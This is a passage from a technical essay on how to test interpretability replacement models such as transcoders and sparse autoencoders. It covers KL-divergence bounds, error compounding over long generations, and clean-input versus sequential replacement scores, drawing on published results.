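Neither test measures $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. The chain rule also applies to it, but the average runs over prefixes that $Q$ writes. The two directions can give very different values. In an invented example, every token is either new or a repeat. After a new token, $P$ produces a repeat with probability 0.0001 and $Q$ with probability 0.001. After a repeat, $P$ repeats again with probability 0.5 and $Q$ with probability 0.99. In long generations, repeats then make up about 0.02 percent of $P$'s tokens and 9 percent of $Q$'s. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is about 0.001 nats per token, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is about 0.06, sixty times as much. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$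 is small because $Q$ goes wrong almost entirely after repeats, which $P$ hardly ever writes. On documents with 1 percent repeats, a teacher-forced test of $P$ against $Q$ would give about 0.017 nats per token.

The sampling settings count as part of $P$ and $Q$. If the sampler discards unlikely tokens, $Q$ may give zero probability to a token that $P$ sometimes produces, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is then infinite.

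### What the total guarantees

Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a statement about outcomes. Let $A$ be any property of the finished text, such as containing the right answer or stopping before token 500. Then

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that every such probability stays within 0.1, the total divergence must be at most $2\times 0.1^2 = 0.02$ nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that allows an average of 0.00002 nats per token. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists Pinsker's inequality alongside the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which stays below 1 however large the divergence is.

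| KL per token (nats) | Total over 1,000 tokens | Pinsker bound | Bretagnolle–Huber bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 5.00 | just under 1 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so Pinsker's bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. At 0.05 nats per token, that happens after 40 tokens. The second bound still applies at 50 nats, but it rules out almost nothing.

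Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, used Pinsker's inequality to compare language models with the human text they imitate. They noted that an average error of just $1/T$ per token over $T$ tokens can make the resulting bound uninformative, and that the bound can't be improved in the worst case. A tiny average error can hide a serious fault. Suppose the replacement model $Q$ opens with a nonsense token in one generation out of ten, never recovers, and otherwise matches the original model $P$ exactly. $P$ never writes the nonsense token, so the total $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that averages about 0.0001 nats per token, even though a tenth of $Q$'s texts are worthless.

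A replacement model can still work well when the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, because the bound has to cover every property of the text at once, including ones nobody cares about. Suppose that at each position $P$ assigns equal probability to two synonyms, while $Q$ assigns them 65 and 35 percent. The divergence is 0.047 nats per token, or 47 nats over 1,000 tokens. Counting the synonyms would distinguish the two models almost every time, but both might solve the same number of problems. Something similar happens in practice. In *Looped Latent Attention*, O'Neill and Reid (2026) compressed a model's cached keys and values to a quarter of their size, with a training divergence of 0.059 nats. The model still solved 80.0 percent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 79.4 percent before compression.

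### Why two runs part company early

A more direct comparison is to run both models side by side and link their random draws, so that they pick the same token as often as their probabilities allow. Statisticians call this a coupling. Suppose the models have a 1 percent chance of picking different tokens at each step while their texts still match. The chance that the texts still match after $n$ tokens is then $0.99^n$, which is 37 percent after 100 tokens and 0.7 percent after 500.

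Current replacement models agree with the original model much less often than that. Ameisen and colleagues reported that the two models' top tokens matched about half the time. If that rate held at every token, and both models always chose their top token, their outputs would match for ten tokens in fewer than one run in a thousand.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the tokens involved. Take two cases with the same 1 percent rate:

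- $P$ chooses between two synonyms at 50 to 50, and $Q$ chooses between them at 51 to 49. The divergence is 0.0002 nats per token, or 0.1 nats over 500 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, no outcome's probability can differ by more than 0.22.
- $P$ is certain of every digit in a long calculation, and $Q$ writes a different digit 1 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.01 nats per token, fifty times larger, and 99.3 percent of $Q$'s runs contain at least one wrong digit.

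Linked runs are equally unlikely to match for 500 tokens in both cases. The synonym case is mild because slight biases in choices that were already random are hard to detect, even across many choices. Pinsker's bound grows with the square root of the length, while the chance of at least one mismatch grows roughly in proportion to the length until it nears 1.

Once the texts differ, comparing them position by position no longer makes sense, since each model is continuing a different text. Two independent runs of $P$ also diverge, so an early split from the original is weak evidence against a replacement model. It is more useful to check whether $P$ would also have produced texts like $Q$'s.

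### Cost that grows with the square of the length

Research on imitation learning offers a way to measure the harm that follows a mistake. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's decisions, such as a driver's, from recordings. Here $P$ is the expert, $Q$ is the learner, and each token is a decision. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, because the learner's decisions change the situations it meets later, the bound on how much worse it performs than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

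The argument is short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that $Q$ makes a mistake on a prefix written by $P$, and let each token cost between 0 and 1. At any given token, the chance that $Q$ leaves $P$'s path there is at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case it never gets back and pays the full cost for all the remaining tokens. Adding this up gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

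Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that quadratic growth really does occur. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen and give a formula for its expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

A learner that copies a single bit from each position to the next makes exactly this many mistakes if it flips the bit with probability $\varepsilon$ each time, because a flipped bit stays wrong until another flip. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 positions, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average under teacher forcing, where every position starts from the correct bit, and 4.7 when it runs freely. Over 1,000 positions, the averages are 1 and 284. An intermediate result in a long written calculation can behave like this bit, because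 once it is wrong, every later step that uses it is wrong too.

### Recoverability

Many mistakes do less lasting damage. Ross and colleagues let $u$ stand for the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls a quantity of this kind the recoverability parameter. The value of $u$ is small for a misplaced comma but large for a wrong digit, unless $P$ tends to correct wrong digits.

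To see how $u$ enters the bound, imagine texts in which $Q$ writes the first $t$ tokens and $P$ writes the rest. Raising $t$ by one changes the author of a single token. This adds at most $u$ to the cost, and only when $Q$ picks differently from $P$. After $T$ such changes, $Q$ has written the whole text. With $J$ for the expected total cost, this gives

$$J(Q) \le J(P) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_Q$$

For $T = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon_Q = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 5. The quadratic bound for the same error rate is 1,000, which is no better than assuming every token is wrong.

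But $\varepsilon_Q$ is the error rate on prefixes that $Q$ writes, so a small error rate on $P$'s prefixes does not guarantee that $\varepsilon_Q$ is small. In the example with repeats, $P$ escapes from a repeat almost at once and $u$ is small, but $Q$ does badly on prefixes that end in a repeat and writes many of them. DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues propose, reduces $\varepsilon_Q$ by on-policy training, in which the learner trains on situations that its own actions led to.

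Researchers could estimate $u$ for a language model without a free-running test. They would replace one token of $P$'s text with a token that $Q$ prefers, let $P$ finish the text, and measure how much worse the result is. The estimate would apply only to the task they tested.

### What log loss changes

Foster and colleagues argue that quadratic growth owes much to the older way of counting errors, one wrong decision at a time. Language models learn by minimising the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. Summed over a text, this is the negative log probability of the whole text, so training fits whole sequences even though it proceeds token by token. They measure the remaining gap by the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over complete texts:

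$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2$$

The squared Hellinger distance, $D_H^2$, never exceeds the KL divergence in either direction. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in total reward is provably at most $4R\,D_H^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. This bound has no explicit dependence on the length $T$. A similar but weaker bound holds for experts that choose at random, as a sampled language model does, with an added term that depends on how variable the expert's results are.

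The central step in the proof for predictable experts relies, like the coupling example, on the fact that both models have generated the same prefix until they first disagree. This makes the chance that they ever disagree the same whether calculated along $P$'s texts or $Q$'s, so the proof can switch from one to the other without introducing a factor of $T$.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with their theory. When they trained networks to copy an expert at a simulated walking task and at an Atari game, performance did not get noticeably worse as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. Small transformers trained to close a series of brackets in the right order did fail more often on longer sequences. The researchers attribute this to the task, which needs a more complex network as the sequence gets longer.

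This reply is less reassuring for replacement models than it looks. $T$ still matters, because $D_H^2$ covers the whole text and can grow with length for a given pair of models. The guarantee that $D_H^2$ stays small assumes that the learner could represent the expert exactly and was trained on the expert's sequences with log loss. A transcoder meets neither condition, since it generally can't copy an MLP exactly and is trained with squared error.

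In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the case where no available model matches the expert. They constructed examples in which one candidate stays within squared Hellinger distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert over the whole sequence, but log-loss training selects another whose distance grows like $\varepsilon^2 T$ until it levels off. They also proved that no objective that sums per-token losses can avoid a factor of $T$ in the worst case. A known statistical method avoids this factor but takes too much computation to be practical.

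These results describe worst cases, which training on log loss avoids if some candidate is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure. They also concern how well training chooses among candidates, so they don't predict how a particular transcoder will behave. But they suggest that training transcoders on next-token log loss instead of squared error would not guarantee good long generations.

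### When errors shrink

A one-line model separates the possible outcomes. Let $d_t$ be the size of the deviation after $t$ tokens. Each token multiplies the existing deviation by a factor $\rho$ and adds a new error $\varepsilon$:

$$d_{t+1} = \rho\,d_t + \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the deviation levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-\rho) = 0.1$, however long the text. After 500 tokens, it reaches 5 with $\rho = 1$ and passes 9,000 with $\rho = 1.02$, although a real system would hit some limit well before 9,000. Errors accumulate without limit only if old errors persist or grow. Ross and colleagues similarly note that $u$ stays small regardless of length if the starting point soon stops affecting the expert's process.

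A language model probably has no single $\rho$. An odd choice of adjective may have no effect two sentences later, while a wrong intermediate result can affect the rest of the answer. Repetition can make further repetition more likely, because each new copy gives the model more text to imitate. An average over all tokens would mix these cases, so it is better to test recovery separately for the behaviour that a circuit is supposed to explain.

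Language models themselves approximate human text with a small error per token, and their generations drift. Braverman and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of plausible choices for the next word, in GPT-2, a 2019 model. Perplexity was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 in the model's own long generations. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found the same upward drift in newer models of up to 72 billion parameters. On ordinary prose, larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones.

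Cao and colleagues explain the drift with a simplified model in which the generator occasionally draws a token that appeared only once in its training data, and everything it generates afterward is disordered. The expected disorder per token then rises in proportion to the probability of such a draw. Real models don't follow this pattern as strictly, and their output can also become too predictable instead of too random, as it did for the largest models after they were trained to follow instructions.

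This evidence is about the gap between a model and human text, but a replacement model $Q$ is meant to match the original model $P$. If $P$ drifts, a faithful $Q$ should drift in the same way. A free-running test that scores $Q$ against human text would count some of $P$'s own faults as errors in $Q$.

### A proposal for bounding discarded detail

All the bounds so far use only the output probabilities of $P$ and $Q$. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman et al., 2026) proposes a research programme that would derive bounds from a network's internal structure. It borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one while tracking which details still affect large-scale measurements. Under repeated coarsening, the influence of some details, called relevant, grows, while the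 influence of others, called irrelevant, shrinks.

Such an analysis would start with a set of features, a cutoff between coarse and fine, and one or more measurable behaviours, each with an allowed error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on those behaviours, and a limit on how much the discarded features could change them. Greenspan and colleagues call the desired property separation of scales, which means that, given the coarse description, changing only the discarded features cannot change the chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount.

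For a transcoder, the discarded part would be its reconstruction error. Greenspan and colleagues object that current tools are designed for accurate reconstruction or readable features and guarantee nothing about what they leave out. The nonlinear gradient closure supports this objection, since one could not tell from its accurate stress that the energy transfer was missing.

This is still a plan, and it doesn't include such a bound for a working language model. Greenspan and colleagues expect the first proofs to be for toy models and under restricted conditions, and they leave open which parts of renormalisation carry over to neural networks. Meanwhile, they suggest checking empirically, by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and seeing whether the chosen behaviour stays within its allowed error.

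Whether a guarantee is useful over a long generation depends heavily on which behaviour it covers. Next-token prediction is one proposed candidate, but a proof that the discarded detail changes each next-token choice at most 1 percent of the time would still allow 99.3 percent of linked runs to differ within 500 tokens. A useful guarantee would have to cover a property of the whole text, or come with evidence that errors in that property shrink from one token to the next.

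## Test a single forward pass, first on clean inputs and then on the replacement's own

A forward pass runs a model once over a fixed text and gives a next-token distribution at every position. Researchers can test a replacement model on a single teacher-forced pass, first with clean-input replacement and then with sequential replacement, in which errors pass from layer to layer.

The clean-input test should come first because it makes faults easier to locate. If its scores are poor, the transcoders need work. If its scores are good but the sequential scores are poor, the problem is how errors propagate between layers.

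### What the clean-input scores measure

The simplest score ignores the model's predictions and looks at each layer's reconstruction. It is called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define it for layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{FVU}_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y_\ell-\hat{y}_\ell\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y_\ell-\bar{y}_\ell\|^2}$$

where $y_\ell$ is the true MLP output, $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{y}_\ell$ is the average output. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always produced the average would score 1.

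Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and their best method left 27 percent of the variance unexplained. That figure is an average over layers that differ widely. When they gave every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained share was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers, over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19 and under 4 percent in the last layer. Their best method allows more active features in difficult layers, but it improved layers 15 to 19 by less than two percentage points, leaving well over a third of the variance there unexplained.

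During both training and evaluation, they also discarded tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of which were the first token of a sequence. Leaving them out is reasonable when fitting a transcoder, because a few huge vectors would dominate the squared error. But a replacement model running by itself has to process the first token, and later positions can attend to it, so researchers should report whether the transcoder or the original MLP handled it.

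A low FVU is also weak evidence that a replacement has captured anything the original model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on versions with random weights. The two groups got similar reconstruction scores in many settings, even though the random networks had learned nothing.

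The other common scores are based on the model's predictions. To compute them on clean inputs, researchers record the input to every MLP in the original model, then run the model again, replacing each MLP's output with its transcoder's output for the recorded input. The attention modules still receive the altered residual stream, so errors can interact to some extent even in this test.

Added cross-entropy is the increase in prediction loss. With $P$ for the original model, $Q$ for the replacement and $x$ for the given text, it is

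$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big]$$

Added cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, and gains at some positions can cancel losses at others. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each of two positions, and the original model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 both times. A replacement that gives it 0.8 and then 0.3125 has the same average loss, so its added cross-entropy is zero. But its average KL divergence from the original is about 0.15 nats per token, which is large for a long generation.

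Researchers sometimes report the loss as a percentage "recovered" relative to deleting the component, which can make a poor substitute look good. If deleting the MLPs raises the loss from 2 nats to 12, and transcoders bring it down to 3, the transcoders have recovered 90 percent. But the replacement model's probability for the correct token is still 2.7 times lower than the original's, on a geometric average.

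Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both models rank the same token first. It is easy to understand, but it counts a drop in the top token's probability from 51 to 49 percent as a complete miss if another token overtakes it, and a drop from 95 to 40 percent as a match if no other token does.

KL divergence compares the whole distributions, so it is the best single score of the three. Researchers should measure it on the original's own generations as well as on documents, because the chain rule applies only to text that the original wrote. They should report a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, alongside the average to show how badly the replacement does at its worst positions.

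### Worse reconstruction with better predictions

FVU and KL divergence can rank two replacement models in opposite orders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) showed this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by building a replacement from the MLP's own neurons, the entries of its long intermediate vector. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero.

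On its own, this pruning worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one matrix per layer to correct the pruned output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,W_{\text{down}}\,a_{\text{top-}k} + b$$

Here $a_{\text{top-}k}$ holds the neurons that survive pruning and $W_{\text{down}}$ is the MLP's existing second matrix. The correction only changes the direction in which each neuron writes, so the replacement stays as sparse as before.

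With the correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, but their FVU was still clearly higher. The same pattern appeared in other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Adding a learned connection from the layer's input lowered the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. In the comparison across models, this connection brought the FVU below that of the transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

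The comparison is a little unfair to transcoders. The correction matrices were trained partly on KL divergence, while ordinary transcoder training optimizes reconstruction, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the training target. This weakens the case that neurons are the better basis for a replacement model, but not the narrower finding that a substitute can reconstruct the MLP's output less accurately and still predict the model's next token better.

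### Were SAE errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, researchers found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) report in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this result puzzled the field and that people called the errors pathological. If SAEs tended to fail in the directions that mattered most, their reconstruction scores would be badly misleading.

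Lee and Heimersheim suspected that a random direction was the wrong comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and the model responds less to a displacement spread evenly over all directions. They tried more realistic displacements, using the difference between two activations from other text, or between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

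Over about two million tokens, the effect of these displacements on the predictions was generally closer to that of SAE errors of the same size. At layer 6, the two effects were nearly the same for most of the SAEs tested. The agreement varied between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Overall, the SAE errors no longer looked pathologically harmful, since the random directions used for comparison had been unusually harmless.

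Testing a model by adding plain random noise to its activations would overestimate how much error it can tolerate, because a transcoder's errors may lie in directions the model responds to.

Lee and Heimersheim also stretched the SAE errors beyond their natural length. The KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then climbed. With SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions, it stayed low until the displacement reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. An error with no visible effect in a clean-input test could therefore do a lot of damage once an earlier layer has enlarged it.

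*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the SAE error vector, and more than 90 percent of its length, from the input activation. Larger SAEs also mostly have large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones. Errors this regular may be less likely to cancel. A hundred errors of equal size add up to about ten times one error if they are independent, but to a hundred times one error if they all point in the same direction. These results are for SAEs and don't establish that a transcoder's errors line up from one token to the next, but researchers could check this with the same recorded activations.

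### Letting errors pass through the layers

In the sequential test, a transcoder receives a disturbed input $h'+\delta$ instead of the original model's $h'$. Its error, compared with what the original MLP produced, then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{TC}(h'+\delta)-\mathrm{MLP}(h') = \big[\mathrm{TC}(h')-\mathrm{MLP}(h')\big] + \big[\mathrm{TC}(h'+\delta)-\mathrm{TC}(h')\big]$$

The first bracket is the error that a clean-input test measures. The second is the transcoder's response to the disturbance, which the training loss never measures directly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a function different from the original's and might do badly on unfamiliar inputs.

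Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a version of this response for very small disturbances. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that converts a tiny change in the input into the resulting change in the output. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3 (1 means the same pattern of response and 0 means no resemblance). Nearly all the similarity came from transcoder features that closely copied single neurons, and the other features on their own reached only about 0.05. In late layers, the pruned neurons did at least as well as the full transcoder on this measure, even without the correction matrix.

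A transcoder can thus reproduce an MLP's outputs reasonably well and still respond quite differently when its input changes.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) suggests comparing three protocols: clean-input replacement, sequential replacement (which it calls "error-propagating") and replacement of one MLP at a time. A substitute that copied each MLP exactly would score similarly under all three, so a large gap between clean-input and sequential scores shows that something is going wrong. It doesn't identify the cause, because the original MLPs would also pass on a disturbance and might amplify it. The gap could therefore be large even if every transcoder responded to the disturbance just as its MLP would.

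Researchers could separate these explanations by running the true MLP on the same disturbed input and calculating $\mathrm{TC}(h'+\delta)-\mathrm{MLP}(h'+\delta)$. If this difference is much larger than the clean-input error, the transcoder is failing on shifted inputs. If the two are about equal, the network is amplifying ordinary errors, and the remedy is to reduce those errors. This test is a recommendation rather than an established procedure.

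### How large the gap can be

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (*ReSAE*, 2026) ran both tests with SAEs that replace the whole residual stream at several layers. They call the clean-input test "teacher-forced" because each SAE receives the correct activation, regardless of errors made by earlier SAEs. Elsewhere the term means that the model is given a fixed text instead of its own output, and both of their tests are teacher-forced in that sense.

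Their method aims to reduce the shift in inputs. Much of the residual stream at one layer is carried forward from earlier layers, so ordinary SAEs at different layers repeatedly encode the same content. Poduval and colleagues fit a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and they train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. When the replacements run together, the program applies the map to the earlier reconstruction, subtracts the prediction from the later activation, and passes the remainder to the later SAE. If an earlier error changed the later activation in the way the map predicts, the subtraction removes that change.

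They tested Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, with SAEs at four, five or seven of them. The ranges below cover the three arrangements.

| Replacement | Added cross-entropy (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs, clean inputs | 0.026–0.058 | 1.03–1.06 |
| New SAEs, sequential | 0.743–1.093 | 2.1–3.0 |
| Ordinary SAEs, sequential | 1.591–2.371 | 4.9–10.7 |

On clean inputs, the new SAEs add very little cross-entropy. In sequential replacement, they add more than ten times as much in every arrangement, though still only about half as much as ordinary SAEs.

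Part of this gap probably comes from using residual-stream SAEs. Each one rewrites the whole running sum, so in a clean-input test the reconstruction at the last chosen layer should overwrite most of the error from earlier layers. A transcoder replaces only one MLP's contribution, and its error stays in the sum in both tests. The gap for transcoders could therefore be much smaller than a factor of ten.

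The results on Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, were more mixed. In sequential replacement, the new SAEs did better than ordinary ones when each SAE could use 160 or 320 active features, but worse with the tightest limits on active features. The new SAEs explained less of the variance at every setting (78 to 86 percent, compared with 82 to 90 percent), so variance explained again did not predict which replacement would preserve the model's predictions.

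### When joint damage is less than the sum

Poduval and colleagues also asked whether the damage from replacing several layers together equals the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. They call the difference overinteraction. For a set of layers $S$, it is

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta\mathrm{CE}(S)-\sum_{\ell\in S}\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\{\ell\})$$

Suppose replacing layer 6 alone adds 0.5 nats, replacing layer 12 alone adds 0.6, and replacing both adds 0.7. The separate effects sum to 1.1, so the overinteraction is −0.4. Replacing both layers is worse than replacing either one, but not as bad as the two separate effects added together.

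A negative value can arise in at least three ways, which the metric can't distinguish. One is overlap. If the SAE at layer 6 has already deleted some information, the SAE at layer 12 can't delete it again, but the sum counts the loss twice. Another is saturation, because a model that already predicts badly has less room to get worse. The errors might also partly offset each other, as Benjamin and Iaccarino found with the errors of the closure and the solver in turbulence.

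An overinteraction near zero shows that single-layer tests predict the joint result, which is useful for deciding which layers to improve. Neither a zero nor a negative value is a sign of quality. In the example, a pair that added the full 1.1 nats would have an overinteraction of zero and do more harm.

In Pythia, ordinary SAEs had large negative values, especially with few active features, while the new SAEs came much closer to zero with 80 or more. If disturbed inputs had made each later SAE do much worse than it did alone, the values would probably have been positive. The ordinary SAEs' result doesn't rule out compounding, because overlap could have outweighed it, but it does show that the combined effect of errors from several layers need not exceed the sum of their separate effects.

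### What the scores for cross-layer transcoders cover

For their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues used a CLT with 10 million features, 88 of them active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent on clean inputs, but when it ran on its own altered activations, its top token matched the original model's in 50 percent of test cases. Their best CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, had 30 million features, 235 of them active on an average token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

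Ameisen and colleagues drew prompts at random from a public dataset of pretraining-style text and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. They did this to exclude "boring" tokens, which almost any reasonable model would get right, so the test cases were not typical tokens.

On ordinary text, the agreement rate could be higher or lower than 50 percent. Highly predictable tokens would probably raise it, while tokens that the original gets wrong would probably lower it, because the original often has several close candidates for those tokens and a small error can change which one ranks first. Researchers would have to measure the rate on complete texts to estimate how long two linked generations would keep matching.

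Two other scores describe attribution graphs. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strength of every edge, scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1, and trace influence backwards from the output. Input tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so all of the influence ends at one or the other. The replacement score is the share that ends at input tokens. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from something other than an error node, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that influence the output strongly.

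For one example prompt, about contacting a patent examiner by telephone, they give these scores:

| Substitute | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equally complete, so their replacement scores probably differ mostly because their paths differ in length. If errors supply a fifth of every node's input, a path of $n$ steps avoids them with a weight of $0.8^n$, which is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four. On a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found average path lengths of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. Combining those lengths with the completeness scores gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This is only a rough check, because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

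If that explanation is right, the CLT scores higher mainly because it takes fewer steps, and its individual nodes are hardly more complete. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the original model may not use these shortcuts, which would make the circuit unfaithful.

The graph comes from a local replacement model whose activations equal the original's, so both scores belong with the clean-input measures. Despite its name, the replacement score doesn't test a running replacement model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski also group it with reconstruction. On that score, pruned neurons did worse than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders at the usual number of active features, although the neurons had done better on KL divergence.

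A good score on typical prompts is also weak evidence of how a replacement model will do on unusual ones. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal from the graph. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was unlike the CLT's training data. A replacement model that drifts during a long generation may also produce text unlike its training data, so tests on ordinary documents could overstate how well it would do on that text.

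### Disturbing both models in the same way

Ameisen and colleagues describe a more direct test of how a CLT responds to a disturbance in their appendix. They changed the residual stream at one token position in both the original model and the local replacement model, and followed the change through later layers. Some disturbances altered a feature in an earlier layer, some followed a feature's encoder direction and some were random. They kept the attention patterns fixed in both models. Without a disturbance, the stored errors make the two models agree exactly, so any difference after one comes from how the models respond to it.

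One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Across the conditions tested with the largest CLT, the similarity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, according to the appendix. When two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, no rescaling can bring the normalised squared error below $1-0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the 0.4 error came from direction, and the size of the change was about right.

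The discrepancies compounded in later layers. The direction became gradually less accurate, while the error in size could become "catastrophically" large, as Ameisen and colleagues put it. Larger CLTs had worse errors in size and slightly worse errors in direction, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately and matched the original's top token more often. Choosing a CLT by its reconstruction score would therefore have favored one that responded slightly less like the original.

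The errors in size may be partly an artefact of the test. The local replacement model freezes the rescaling factors that normally keep activations within bounds, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why the sizes drifted so far. A complete replacement model recalculates those factors at every layer, so its errors might grow less. But the frozen factors don't explain the gradual loss of direction as easily.

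Comparing features by relative importance gave a better result. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. A graph can therefore be a fair guide to which connections matter even if it predicts the size of their effects poorly. It predicts effects many layers downstream much less well.

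Per-layer transcoders had roughly the same similarity in direction as CLTs. Their squared error was smaller one layer after the disturbance but grew slightly faster over later layers. It may grow faster because per-layer transcoders form a longer chain of substitutes, while a CLT feature can affect a distant layer without passing through every layer in between.

### Image models that kept their accuracy

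Sequential replacement can work well. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP's image network is a transformer that cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. The model chooses a label using one additional token that collects information about the whole picture. The transcoders learned from the original model's activations, then ran on activations that their own replacements had altered.

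When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs only for the additional token, accuracy hardly changed, even with all 12 layers replaced. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, was 61.74 percent, compared with 61.65 percent for the original model. Replacing the MLPs for every token in the last five layers did not lower accuracy either, which was 62.08 percent.

Both are partial replacements. In the first, the original MLPs still process every image patch, and the additional token can read those patches at each layer. In the second, the first seven layers are untouched and errors have only five layers in which to build up. Replacing all the MLPs for all the tokens gave very different results depending on the model, the dataset and the rule that selected active features:

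| Version and dataset | Selection rule | Variance explained | Original accuracy | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patches, CIFAR-100 | Top-k | 91.0% | 61.65% | 51.12% |
| Small patches, CIFAR-100 | JumpReLU | 93.7% | 65.97% | 62.45% |
| Small patches, CIFAR-100 | Top-k | 93.7% | 65.97% | 58.82% |
| Small patches, ImageNet-100 | JumpReLU | 95.1% | 84.34% | 83.12% |
| Small patches, ImageNet-100 | Top-k by absolute value | 90.8% | 84.34% | 70.78% |

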